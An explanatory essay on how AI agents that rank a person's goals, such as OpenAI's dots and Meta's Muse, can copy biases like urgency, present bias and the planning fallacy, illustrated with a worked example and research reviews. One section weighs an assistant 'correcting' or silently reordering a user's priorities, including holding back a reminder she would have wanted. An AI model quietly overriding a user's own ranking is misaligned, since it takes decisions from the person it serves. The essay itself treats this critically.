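# Human decision biases in AI systems that rank a person's goals

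## What it means for an AI system to rank someone's goals

A goal is an outcome a person wants, such as funding for next year's research. A task is a piece of work that serves a goal, such as writing the grant application. Most people have more goals and tasks than they can attend to in a day, so they have to put some first, and software has long influenced that order. Mail programs sort by time of arrival and to-do lists by due date, using fixed rules that anyone can understand.

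An AI system that ranks a person's goals uses what they have written, scheduled and done to estimate what matters to them and what can wait, then shows them some things ahead of others. Sometimes it produces a numbered list. More often it sends a single message to their phone, and they don't see most of the ranking, which consists of the things it sent no message about. The choices and statements it learns from go wrong in predictable ways. People do trivial work because it has a deadline, put off unpleasant jobs, and underestimate how long nearly everything will take.

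### What current assistants do

OpenAI launched its dots on 29 September 2026, and its post *Introducing dots* presents them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". At first, among individual subscribers, only those on the $100-a-month plan could have one. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them to the $20 plan and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta had released a similar agent, Muse, in the United States a few weeks before the first dots, and it had 4 million users by early October, according to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026). The Indian Express counts Instinct, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot and Microsoft's Autopilot among the competitors.

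These agents read data from the apps and accounts a person connects. A dot can read email and calendars from Google, Microsoft and iCloud, and files on Google Drive, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Global Reach of AI Agents Dots to ChatGPT Subscribers*. Muse can connect to Meta's own apps and to others including Google Workspace, Spotify and Apple Health, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*. The user sets access for each app, and can let Muse read mail but not send it.

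A dot, OpenAI's personal agent, finds things to raise in two ways. It runs scheduled checks, such as looking at the calendar every morning, and it does what OpenAI calls proactive research. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes the company's help pages, which say that between requests a dot can save private notes and read sources it has permission to access, but its research tools cannot message other people, change content through plugins or control a browser. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include an unexpected rise in an internet bill and a television that now costs $300 less than the user paid. The showcase example at launch was a tester who had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, the dot prepared the invoice and sent it once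 the tester approved. OpenAI's brief explanation of how a dot chooses among the many things it might raise is that dots "learn what matters to you".

Muse is easier to inspect because users can open its working files, as TIME did. The instructions in them tell the agent to infer goals that users "have not said out loud", update its profile of the user every hour and analyse the day's conversations every night. The agent also tracks which prompts get a response. One example in the instructions reads "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Meta did not dispute any of this. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) puts more weight on goals that people state. It describes Muse helping someone plan for a goal they have shared, then carrying the work forward and making suggestions along the way.

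The user gets a stream of small interruptions, some of them very good. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, describes agents that watch his inbox, calendar and to-dos and decide what to nudge him about. An ordinary nudge is a reminder to answer a message by the deadline stated in it. He expects email to turn into a to-do list that the assistant curates, but warns that users will switch off an agent that interrupts too much.

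Both companies have detailed rules about approval. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, though it completes some "low-risk" tasks without sign-off, and a separate program called the Sentinel checks everything it sends to the internet. Dots come with built-in rules for when to act and when to ask. Users can add their own rules that allow an action, require approval for it or block it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*. The user approves every purchase and always handles some jobs, such as changing a password.

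These rules all govern actions, not the choice of what to mention. A dot needs approval to send an invoice, but not to decide that the invoice is worth a message this morning and a half-written grant application isn't. The available records don't help much, because, as the companies describe them, they leave out whatever the agent came across and dropped. Muse keeps an audit trail of what it has done and plans to do, and dots now have a view of work in progress, things they are watching and finished jobs. A user who suspects that a dot has the wrong idea of what matters can ask it not to use certain information, but cannot delete individual memories. According to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, clearing what a dot has retained means deleting the dot.

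### Urgency, importance and bias

Urgency is how soon an option expires, and importance is how much its outcome matters to the person. The two vary independently, and a small example with invented numbers shows why a system has to treat them separately.

Ruth, a researcher, has two tasks at 9 a.m. An expense report is due at noon; it takes an hour, and she forfeits a $200 reimbursement if she is late. A grant application is due at 5 p.m. The grant is worth $20,000 and she thinks she has a one in ten chance of getting it, so finishing the application is worth about $2,000 on average, ten times as much as the report. Ruth starts with the expense report, which is more urgent but less important.

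That may or may not be a mistake. It depends on how much work the application still needs:

| Work left on the application | Report first | Application first, without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Both done, by 4 p.m. | Application done, report missed |
| 7½ hours | Report done, application half an hour late | Application done, report missed |
| 9 hours | Report done, application missed | Both missed |

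If the application needs six more hours of work, Ruth can start with the report and still finish both. If it needs nine, she can't finish it in time, so she may as well do the report and collect her $200. Starting with the report loses her the grant only in the middle row. Doing the urgent task first is therefore not by itself evidence of a mistake, and a system that always ranked important tasks first would leave Ruth worse off in two of the three cases.

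A decision bias is a pattern in which someone's choices depart from what serves their own aims. Unlike random error, it is predictable. If Ruth sometimes taps the wrong item, her slips go in all directions and roughly cancel over a few hundred choices. But if she tends to choose whatever expires soonest even when another task is worth more (psychologists call this the mere urgency effect), her errors all go the same way. More data makes this pattern clearer, so a learning system will pick it up more firmly.

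A system could look for a person's "own aims", as the definition calls them, in three kinds of preferences. Observed preferences are those shown by what a person does, such as Ruth opening the report. Stated preferences are what she says she wants, as when Ruth told her assistant on Sunday evening that the grant was her priority for the month. Considered preferences are what she would endorse when informed and calm. For Ruth, that means knowing that the application needs seven and a half hours, and not having just read a reminder from the finance office.

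Nobody can observe Ruth's considered preferences directly, not even Ruth, so a system has to estimate them from what she says and does, and neither is fully reliable. She may act against her considered preferences, but people also announce ambitious goals that they would not endorse on reflection, so behaviour is sometimes the better evidence. Current assistants use both. A goal that someone shares with Muse is a stated preference, while goals that Muse infers and notes about which nudges work rest largely on observed preferences.

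### Four things a system can do with a bias

Suppose the middle row is correct, Ruth has seven and a half hours of work left, and she has a long record of choosing the task with the nearest deadline. Her assistant could respond to that record in four ways.

An assistant *copies* the bias when it learns a ranking from Ruth's choices as if they showed what she values. It has seen her pick the nearer deadline on most mornings, so it ranks the expense report first. This seems natural to Ruth, who does the report and misses the grant deadline by half an hour.

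*Modelling* the bias means representing it explicitly and separately from how much she values each task. The assistant can then predict that she will open the report at nine and infer from the same record that she values the application more than her choices suggest. A designer could use the model for several purposes, including selling her something when she is easiest to hurry, so the model alone doesn't determine what to show her.

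*Planning around* the bias means keeping Ruth's goals but arranging her tasks so that she still finishes them despite the bias. The assistant might fill in the expense report overnight from her receipts, so that it needs only two minutes of her time at 11.30. It might also book a colleague to read her grant draft at eleven, which gives the grant an early deadline and Ruth a reason to start on it at nine. Ruth is still drawn to deadlines, but she has time to finish both tasks because the report takes two minutes instead of an hour.

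*Correcting* for the bias means giving a ranking that differs from Ruth's because hers looks distorted. At nine the assistant puts the application first and tells her why: the work will probably take until 4.30, and she will lose the grant if she does the report first. This advice is right if the assistant's facts are correct. But perhaps Ruth finished the application on paper last night and only has to type it in, or she needs the $200 for a bill this week. In either case the assistant has made a false correction, meaning it has questioned or overridden a ranking she had good reason for.

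These can overlap. If the assistant holds back the finance office's reminder until 11.30, that looks like planning around the bias, but if Ruth would have wanted the reminder at nine, it is also a small correction that she can't see. It also matters why Ruth chose her order. If she went to the report because she thought the application needed six hours, her order was sensible given that belief, and she lacks only a better estimate. Telling her "this will probably take seven and a half hours" and leaving the order to her may be all the help she needs.

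### Why copying is the default

Copying a bias is the only one of the four responses that requires no decision. To model a bias, plan around it or correct for it, a designer has to specify something about it. But if a designer trains a system to predict what Ruth will open next and shows her the predictions as a ranking, the ranking copies her bias without the designer specifying anything about it.

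Suppose Ruth chooses between tasks as if she added a bonus for a near deadline to what each task is worth to her. Her expense report is worth $200, and its noon deadline adds the equivalent of $2,500, for a total of $2,700. Her grant application is worth $2,000, and its 5 p.m. deadline adds $500, for a total of $2,500. She picks the report. A system that observes only this choice, and attributes the whole total to the kind of task, will infer that expense reports matter more to Ruth than grant applications. It will then rank them that way even in a week with no deadlines near, when Ruth herself would choose the application.

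A better learner would take the deadlines into account and infer that their nearness influences her choices. It would predict those choices accurately in both the quiet week and the busy one. It would also reproduce her bias in full, because its target was accurate prediction and the bias affects what she chooses.

The system can't tell from this record alone that something is off. Suppose Ruth's colleague Tomas has the same two tasks, but his finance office freezes his project account whenever a report is late, so the noon deadline is actually worth $2,500 to him. He also picks the report, with good reason, and his log looks exactly like Ruth's, yet the right ranking for him is wrong for her. More mornings like this won't separate the two cases, because a pull towards deadlines and a real cost of lateness both appear when a deadline is near. The system needs something from outside the log,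 such as what Ruth said on Sunday, what she thinks of the day afterwards, or an assumption about how deadlines affect people in general.

Two features of the current products may push further in the same direction. The first is that deadlines are easy to find in text. The finance office's email gives a noon deadline, but nothing in Ruth's mailbox measures how much the grant matters to her, so an agent that works from mail will tend to have better information about urgency than about importance. The second is that the agent learns from responses. If people answer a nudge about a noon deadline faster than a nudge about a long piece of writing, an agent that tracks which nudges work will drift towards deadlines. The agent's ranking also affects the data it learns from, because Ruth is more likely to do whatever it puts at the top, and each time she does, the log records another choice of the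 urgent task.

OpenAI describes the appeal of dots as work "done the way you would do it". That is what a user wants for an invoice, but if the system also decides as the user would whether to do the invoice now, it inherits any flaws in the user's decisions. A company that says it only gives people what they choose is therefore ranking observed preferences above stated and considered ones. This approach presumes less about the user and spares the company from deciding which of a stranger's habits are mistakes. But it is still a design choice that affects what people get done, and it needs a defence as much as correcting people's habits does.

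A system that ranks someone's goals needs a rule for when to follow the person's own order and when to offer another. The rule must set how strong the evidence of distortion has to be, since Ruth and Tomas look the same from outside. It must weigh a missed grant against the harm of interrupting someone who was right. It must also settle whose judgement counts when the system and the person disagree, and whether the system should report the disagreement, suggest a different order or present a list it has already rearranged. The rule also has to work for a system that sees much of someone's mail and calendar but doesn't know most of their reasons.

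## How urgency, present bias and poor time estimates distort priorities

Starting with the expense report lost Ruth the grant only when the application needed seven and a half hours. Before a system treats a choice like hers as distorted, its designer needs to know how often people put urgent tasks first without good reason, and what distinguishes those cases from sensible ones. Psychologists and economists have studied people's tendencies to favour whatever expires soonest, give extra weight to immediate burdens, and underestimate how long work takes. Any of these could have led Ruth to start with the expense report, and their effects are worse in combination.

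### The mere urgency effect

In *The Mere Urgency Effect*, Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) ran five experiments to isolate the effect of a deadline. People chose between a task with a larger reward and one with a smaller reward that expired sooner. In the first experiment, according to the Press Herald, the researchers offered 124 people in a lab two product-review tasks, one earning three Hershey's Kisses and the other five. Almost everyone chose the five. Another group learned that one task had to be finished within 10 minutes and the other within 24 hours. A computer program appeared to assign the rewards at random, but it always gave the three chocolates to the task with the short deadline. In that group, 31% chose the three chocolates.

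Why We Buy, a marketing newsletter, reports that 13.3% of people took the smaller reward without the short deadline. If that is right, the deadline changed the choice of about 18 people in 100, and 69 in 100 still took the better-paid task. Government Executive's *'Urgency Bias' Is Killing Your Productivity* (2018) reports that "more people chose" the worse task, which is true of this experiment only in comparison with the group that had no short deadline.

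In later experiments, students and paid online workers chose between tasks for money or gift cards. In one experiment, the urgent task paid 12 cents and the other paid 16. In another, the choice was between gift cards of $20 and $25. The work, which included typing captchas backwards, took about three minutes, so a ten-minute limit left everyone enough time to finish.

The researchers attribute this effect to short deadlines drawing attention to the time available and away from the payoff. *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines*, a Johns Hopkins press release (Ercolano, 2018), reports two results consistent with this explanation. The effect was stronger in people who saw themselves as generally busy, and weaker when the researchers reminded people of the payoffs at the moment of choice. The second result matters more to a designer, because a system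 can remind people what each task is worth and still let them choose the order.

Zhu doubts that the popular Eisenhower matrix, which sorts tasks into four boxes by urgency and importance, helps much, because people answer messages before sorting them. An assistant that reads messages first could sort them before the person replies, but it would still need to know how important each task is.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of these experiments, which is a reason for caution given the replication record of the journal they appeared in. FORRT, a public collection of replication attempts, covers 38 studies from the *Journal of Consumer Research* on its page for the journal. Of the five most recent entries, from 2019 and 2020, four are failures and one is mixed. Researchers may choose doubtful findings to replicate, so these results don't give a failure rate for the whole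 journal.

Contrary to an urgency bias, people in the closest test gave deadlines too little weight. *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance* (Wu, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, used a game in which players ordered six tasks, each with a point value, a deadline and a length. Points turned into a bonus of up to $1. In the first experiment, the deadlines never allowed a player to finish all six tasks. Players favored the valuable tasks and largely neglected the deadlines, which lost them points, especially when the urgent tasks and the valuable ones were different. Players who could lay out the whole sequence in advance came close to the best possible score. In the second experiment, when all tasks were equally long, players' orders had a correlation of 0.41 with a strict most-points-first order and only 0.09 with a strict nearest-deadline-first order.

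Wu writes that the mere urgency effect "did not replicate here", but the two designs differ considerably. Wu's tasks ranged from about 50 to 450 points, a far wider spread than three chocolates against five, and the instructions told players to earn as many points as they could. The deadlines were also real constraints, so players who ignored them lost something. Both results could easily be true. People may overrate a deadline when they face a single choice with small stakes, and underrate deadlines when they are managing a scored list of tasks. A system that assumed everyone overrates urgency would have made Wu's players perform worse.

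### Good reasons for doing the urgent thing first

Outside the lab there are plenty of sound reasons to start with whatever expires soonest. Zhu and colleagues designed their experiments to remove the obvious ones:

| Reason to do the urgent task first | Could it explain the experiments? |
|---|---|
| It is easier, or closer to being finished | No. Both tasks were the same work |
| Its payoff is quicker or more certain | No. Anyone could start either task at once and finish in minutes |
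| It clears the way for the important task | No. Each person could do only one |
| A short offer suggests something valuable | No. The rewards were stated, and the short task unlocked nothing further |
| Somebody else is waiting, or has a promise | Not tested. Nobody was waiting |
| Lateness has a cost of its own, such as a fee | Not tested. There was no such cost |

The last two rows cover much of what arrives in an ordinary inbox. Most deadlines in Ruth's mail belong to other people, who will have to chase her, wait or do without if she misses them. Answering such a message first can be a way of keeping her word, and its value to her may not appear in any figure the assistant can read. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a deadline alone can change some people's choices, but much weaker evidence about how much of a working person's deadline-chasing has that cause.

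People can sincerely intend to clear the way for a large task by doing small ones first, and still be wrong to do so. *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (Kaufmann, 2021) models people who underestimate how much harder work will feel once they are tired. Someone who expects to be as fresh at four o'clock as at nine sees little harm in doing the small job first. In the model, such people put urgent but unimportant tasks ahead of important ones that can wait. This result is theoretical, but it fits a familiar experience in which someone does the small jobs first to free up the afternoon and is then too tired for the large one.

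### Present bias

Deadlines pull people towards some tasks. Present bias pushes them away from others, typically those with an unpleasant cost today and a reward later. The standard formula gives a payoff R that arrives in t days a value today of

b · δ^t · R

The factor δ (delta) represents ordinary discounting. At δ = 0.99, a payoff loses about 1% of its value for each day of waiting. The factor b, a number below 1, represents present bias. It multiplies every cost and benefit after today once, while those felt today count in full.

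Suppose a task takes effort valued at 10 on the day and brings a benefit valued at 15 a week later. Let δ = 1, so that delay alone does not reduce value, and let b = 0.6. A week before the task, both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so the task looks worth 0.6 × 15 − 0.6 × 10 = 3, and the person plans to do it. On the day, the effort counts in full as 10 but the benefit counts as only 0.6 × 15 = 9. The task now looks like a loss of 1, and the person puts it off despite having learned nothing new.

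People with this bias plan to do any task whose benefit exceeds the effort, but on the last possible day they do it only if b times the benefit exceeds the effort. With b = 0.6 and an effort of 10, they plan tasks with a benefit between 10 and 16.7 but never do them. With a milder bias of b = 0.7, a task with a benefit of 15 seems just worth doing today, with a net value of 0.7 × 15 − 10 = 0.5. Doing it tomorrow seems better, at 0.7 × (15 − 10) = 3.5, so the person puts it off until the last day and then does it. A firm deadline therefore gets this task done when b is 0.7 but not when b is 0.6.

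*Procrastination with variable present bias* (2016) recounts a 1981 study by the economist Richard Thaler, which asked how much money people would want later in place of $15 today. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in a decade. These answers are evidence that people discount more steeply over short delays. The one-month answer implies that money should grow about 32-fold in a year, while the ten-year answer implies growth of about 21% a year. Someone with those preferences might plan today to invest $20 next month for $100 in a decade, then not do it when next month comes.

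Newer experiments use work instead of money and ask each person to choose twice. In *Temptation* (2024), subjects divide 360 small tasks between day two and day nine at several exchange rates. Putting off all 360 means doing 240 on day nine at one rate and 720 at another. Subjects choose on day zero and again on day two. Under the formula, those who shift more work to day nine the second time show present bias, provided that nothing else has changed. A personal assistant has a rough version of the same data from records of what the user planned on Sunday and did on Tuesday.

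*Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) found that intermediate deadlines, which seem a natural remedy if present bias keeps people from starting, made a negligible difference to performance. It repeated a 2002 study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch that had been the best-known evidence for such deadlines for twenty years. Participants in the original study had three weeks to proofread three texts, with a payment for each error found and a penalty for each day late. Those who had evenly spaced deadlines imposed on them did best. The replication had 124 participants and doubled the pay, and an almost identical run with 120 people the year before gave virtually the same results.

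The replication did find that people want deadlines. Among those free to set their own, 93% set a binding one for each of the first two texts, on average 11.6 and 7.8 days before the end. But even the group with the highest completion rate, which had imposed deadlines, submitted only 52% of its texts. The replication wasn't exact, because it was run without the original materials and participants entered corrections on a computer. Still, it is evidence against the idea that an assistant can fix procrastination by spreading due dates across a calendar.

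### The planning fallacy

People also underestimate how long tasks will take. In a classic 1994 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, students finishing a thesis predicted on average that they would need about 34 days. They took about 55, and only around 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Their average estimate was only about 49 days even if everything went as badly as possible. The usual explanation is that people picture the steps of the task and neglect how long similar tasks have taken before. This distortion is therefore the easiest of the three to correct, at least for an assistant with a record of past durations. The assistant could multiply each estimate by a fixed factor, such as the 1.39 discussed in the section on computing the order of goals.

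Deadlines also affect people's time estimates when they shouldn't. In a second set of experiments by Zhu, which Ercolano describes, people with a distant deadline judged the same task to be harder, and committed more time and money to it, than people with a near one. The effect shrank when the task was well defined or the person had done it before. A distant deadline can therefore make a task look daunting, which makes it easy to put off. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) presents a related theoretical model, in which uncertainty about how long a task will take leads people to delay committing to it until the deadline is so close that waiting longer would do more harm than good.

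Telling people clearly how long a task will take seems to reduce delay. The Keller Center's *The Power of Duration in Reducing Task Delays* reports an experiment that described a task as taking "three minutes", "179,996 milliseconds" or "0.21% of a day", all about the same length. Only "three minutes" reduced delay. A three-minute task is an easy case, though, and a realistic estimate for a long task could instead put people off.

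Ruth's morning shows how the three biases combine. Suppose she has known about the grant for a month, but present bias has kept her from starting the application until the final day. She thinks it will take six hours when it will take seven and a half, so she expects to finish both tasks with an hour to spare. The noon deadline draws her to the expense report first, and she finishes the application at half past five, half an hour late. Had she done an hour of it the day before, she would have finished both on time. Had the noon deadline not drawn her to the report, she could have started with the application, losing $200 but keeping her chance at the grant. A correct estimate would have shown her that she couldn't finish both on time, and she might have changed the order, although a strong enough pull from the noon deadline would still have sent her to the report first. The assistant doesn't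 have to correct all three biases, and the time estimate is probably the easiest and least presumptuous to correct.

Poor estimates may also explain why deadlines sometimes do harm. Hyndman and Bisin cite an earlier experiment of their own in which participants did worse with deadlines that barred late submission than with no deadlines. They left the work until near the deadline, then couldn't finish because they had misjudged how hard it was. In another study they cite, participants could earn $95 by logging 75 hours of study in five weeks. About 40% of those who also had to meet weekly targets succeeded, compared with more than 60% of those who could spread the hours as they liked. A deadline takes away the chance to do the work on a better day, which people who underestimate the work are the most likely to need.

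### Telling a distortion from a real reason

A system looking at Ruth's record should begin by checking whether her order costs her anything. It should add up how long the tasks will take, using the time that similar ones took her before in place of her own estimates. If everything fits before the deadlines in the order she chose, there is nothing to explain. If it doesn't, the system can work through the following checks:

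| What to check | Counts towards a distortion | Counts towards a real reason |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if she is late | Nothing, or she has missed similar deadlines without harm | A fee, a frozen account, a colleague who can't proceed |
| How she treats deadlines with no consequence, such as a sale or a date her software filled in | She rushes for these too | She lets them pass |
| Sunday's plan against Tuesday's action | She drops the same kind of task every time, with no news in between | She changed the plan after a message, a call or a new fact |
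| Her estimates against actual times | She runs over by a similar proportion each time, and her order makes sense only on her estimates | Her estimates are good, and her order still looks odd |
| What she says on a calm day afterwards | She wishes she had done it differently | She would do the same again |

The second check best distinguishes Ruth from Tomas, the colleague whose account freezes when a report is late, because he has no reason to hurry for a coupon that expires at noon. If Ruth hurries for one and gives up something she values more, her data contain a natural version of Zhu's experiment. These cases need some care, because she may simply want the coupon.

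A rise in activity before a deadline is, by itself, poor evidence of bias. *Deadlines make you productive, but what do they do to your motivation?*, a study of university students before exams, offers the mere urgency effect as one possible reason why studying increases. Another is that guilt about not studying makes other activities less attractive. Leaving work until late can also be sensible if the person expects to know more by then.

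A single choice is very weak evidence of urgency bias. In the chocolate experiment, 31% of people chose the worse task under a short deadline and 13.3% did so without one, so the deadline accounts for only about 57% of the worse choices made under it (17.7 out of 31). The researchers had already removed every good reason they could think of for choosing the worse task, but people can have such reasons in ordinary life. If, for every 31 choices like these, another 30 had a sound reason that the assistant couldn't see, the deadline would account for only about 29% of the total, and an assistant that objected every time would be wrong more than two times in three. A consistent pattern across several checks is much better evidence, but estimating the strength of a person's bias from it requires the methods described under inferring what matters from biased choices.

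The last check, asking the person, also has problems. If the assistant asks Ruth on the evening she missed the grant, she will probably regret the expense report, even if it was a reasonable choice given what she knew at nine. The assistant should also ask on days when the urgent task came first and nothing went wrong, and it should ask more than once because her answer will depend partly on her mood.

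## Collecting goals and allowing for mood

Every check on Ruth's record depends on the assistant knowing her goals. The assistant can ask her, watch what she does, or draft a list and let her correct it. Each method misses some goals, and all three are less reliable when she is in an unusual mood, because mood affects what people say, do and bother to correct.

### Asking

People know things about their goals that no log contains, but they forget to mention many of their goals. In *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), MBA students listed the objectives relevant to choosing a business school, a choice they had recently made. The 62 students who correctly completed the exercise listed an average of 7.4 objectives. They then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of 28. They ticked 13.6 on average, of which 7.6 matched nothing they had written. One student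 in ten had left out the objective they later ranked first, and 71% had left out at least one of their top five.

Ticking "availability of electives" takes no effort, so the number of ticks probably overstates what the students had forgotten. The rankings are stronger evidence of forgetting, but they also show that an open question brings out most of what people care about. On average, students had thought of 3.6 of their top five objectives without help. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found that people produce more objectives when they have category headings to work through, or when someone warns them that their list is incomplete. An assistant could therefore ask Ruth about her health, her family and her money, one at a time, and then ask what she has left out.

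Assistants rarely ask about a person's preferences without being prompted. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATRBench, a benchmark that measures whether an agent asks about standing preferences before it needs them. Each of its 20 simulated users has about 14 hidden preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events, and never volunteers them. The agent first helps the user with everyday tasks and can ask any questions along the way. Then the user goes offline, and the agent has to handle new tasks where the right action depends on a hidden preference, such as responding to an invitation to a crowded event.

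The researchers tested eight models that were current in the spring of 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. With no special instructions, the models got 15.0% to 23.7% of the later tasks right. When given the relevant preference, they got 82.5% to 96.7% right. The first range is low partly because the researchers kept only tasks that an agent usually fails without the preference, so it doesn't mean that assistants get four in five ordinary errands wrong.

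Encouraging the models to ask made little difference. When the instructions explained what a standing preference was and said that the agent could ask about one, six of the eight models almost never did. When the instructions required one such question per session, seven complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions uncovered a hidden preference. The best result under either instruction closed 15.5% of the gap. The scoring is a little harsh, since a sensible question about something outside the user's 14 preferences earned nothing. Even so, the models' main difficulty was choosing what to ask. More questions of the same quality would mostly annoy the user, but category headings like those that helped people might help the models too.

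### Watching

Watching what people do can reveal goals they don't think to mention. Ruth might never list "keep the lab's equipment running" as a goal even if she spends four hours a week on it.

A system cannot detect a goal from behaviour alone if the person has always neglected it. In the month when present bias kept Ruth from starting her grant application, her computer recorded almost no work on it. A system that measured importance by hours spent would have ranked the grant near the bottom of her list just when she most needed a reminder. Behaviour is also ambiguous. Someone who looks up home prices in another city may want a stable home for a growing family or may want to leave a community where they no longer belong, and more browsing data won't necessarily show which.

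A system can sometimes avoid the first problem if it was watching when the person formed the intention. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProMemAgent*, describe an agent that uses video and audio from wearable devices to notice, for instance, that someone has run out of oat milk, and to remind them when they later pass a grocery store. Their benchmark has 1,000 timelines of 200 everyday events each. In some, the person has already dealt with the matter or never had the intention, so an agent that always sends a reminder scores badly. ProMemAgent beat the strongest alternative by 9.7 points on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and needless reminders. But a wish to change careers usually isn't visible in the way an empty carton is, and the agent has to record much of the person's day.

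Xu and colleagues write that Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots still rely largely on users to state their goals. That may be how the products mostly work, but TIME found instructions in Muse's files for it to infer unstated goals as well.

### Drafting a list for the person to correct

Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, argue for combining the two methods. The system proposes goals based on what it has seen, the person edits and endorses them, and the record keeps endorsed goals separate from guesses. This separation matters for ranking because if a guess looks the same as something Ruth said, the assistant may later cite its own inference to her as her stated priority.

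The most developed system of this kind is Tempo, which Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, built at Stanford. It starts with twelve questions about the person's roles, typical weekday, sources of stress, recent changes, and what matters to or concerns them in six areas of life. The questions don't ask for goals directly. Tempo then takes screenshots as the person uses their computer and deletes any that contain details such as card numbers. A second filter drops material that the person would probably not expect it to use. A language model describes what is left and sorts it into four levels, which the examples here illustrate with the first author's own data:

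| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | One thing happening on screen, with no claim about why | Browsing YouTube search results for classical music |
| Action | Consecutive operations with one purpose | Looking up Gareth Bale's career after messaging a friend about football |
| Activity | Actions that recur and share a motive | Managing homesickness through music, food, news and family messages |
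| Striving | A long-term pursuit behind one or more activities | Preserving cultural identity and family ties while living abroad |

Tempo divides operations into actions where the person's purpose seems to change, which may not be where they switch apps. It compares each proposed activity with the existing ones to decide whether to merge them, and treats a new activity as provisional until it recurs. It then drafts strivings, the psychologist Robert Emmons's term for the things a person is typically trying to do, and has the model check its own draft for redundancy and vagueness.

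The person can reword a striving or activity, move an activity to a different striving, merge two items or remove one. In one case, Tempo had taken the first author's Slack messages about ethics paperwork as a sign that the author wanted to build a professional network. Removing that activity made Tempo reassign the messages to research and merge two strivings. Tempo keeps every edit as a constraint, so later rounds of inference can't undo it.

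Sapkota and colleagues tested Tempo for a week with 14 people, who saw its conclusions only at the end. Participants rated each striving from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The mean rating for accuracy was 1.25, and 80% of strivings scored 1 or higher. Tempo produced about five strivings per person, so on average about one per person scored below 1.

Two simpler versions of Tempo running on the same screenshots were almost exactly as accurate, at 79% each, so the accuracy figure is little evidence for Tempo's particular design. The twelve questions did help Tempo distinguish what people cared about from what they merely did. With the questions, 87% of strivings scored 1 or higher for capturing something that "currently matters to me", compared with 73% without them. Participants also rated how far each whole list reflected what mattered to them and not just what they happened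 to do. The version with neither levels nor questions averaged 0.07. Adding the levels raised this to 0.79, and adding the questions as well gave 0.57. With so few participants, the difference between 0.79 and 0.57 could easily be chance.

The levels also helped people make corrections. When participants could trace a striving down to the activities and actions behind it, 93% said they could understand why the system had produced it, compared with 43% when they had only the screenshots. The difference is large, but the two views showed different strivings, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. Participants still struggled to replace a wrong striving. One said, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and wanted a few alternatives to choose from.

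Some participants behaved differently because they were being watched. One worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp. Their logs partly recorded what they wanted to be seen doing, which is closer to a stated preference than an observed one. Others forgot that the software was running, which gives more natural data but makes their consent less meaningful. The strivings also leaned towards work, because many things that participants called central to their lives, including relationships and health, happened away from the computer. Tempo also made errors when it gave too much weight to answers to the opening questions, and one participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer."

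Several participants accepted strivings they found validating without looking at the evidence, and this risk grows when chatbots flatter their users. A person's approval of a list is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The Barnum effect, people's tendency to see themselves in vague descriptions that would fit almost anyone, may also have raised the accuracy ratings.

Letting an AI write the goals can also make people less likely to pursue them. In an experiment with 470 people, *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, 2026) compared goals that people wrote themselves with goals that a language model wrote from their personal reflections. The model's goals were much better by the usual SMART criteria (specific, measurable and so on), but people felt less ownership of them and less commitment to them. Two weeks later, 72.8% of those who had written their own had acted on at least two goals, compared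 with 46.6% of those with the model's goals. This suggests that Ruth's assistant should ask for her goals before drafting any, and keep her wording even if the model's is tidier.

### Hot states, cold states and projection bias

Mood can affect which goals come to mind. It also affects how much each goal seems to matter, and researchers have measured this second effect more closely.

A hot state is one such as hunger, anger, fear or craving, which strongly pushes a person to act, and a cold state is its calm counterpart. Calm people underestimate how differently they will behave in a hot state, and people in a hot state find it hard to imagine that it will pass. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, explain both errors with one idea, projection bias. People know in which direction their tastes will change, but underestimate by how much.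 In the model,

predicted value = (1 − a) · value in the future state + a · value in the current state

where a is between 0 and 1. At a = 0, the person predicts their future tastes correctly, and at a = 1 they assume that they will always feel as they do now.

Suppose that on a typical day Ruth values her grant application at 80 on some scale and a book chapter at 65. One Thursday evening, another funder rejects her, and the grant feels worth only 20. With a = 0.4, she predicts that next week it will be worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56. That is below 65, so she sincerely tells her assistant to put the chapter first for the rest of the month, but by Sunday she would want the grant first again.

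The model fits the results of an experiment with office workers by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, which Loewenstein and colleagues describe. The workers chose a snack to receive a week later, either late in the afternoon, when they would probably be hungry, or just after lunch. They also made the choice at one of those two times. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack:

| | Will be hungry when it arrives | Will be full when it arrives |
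|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

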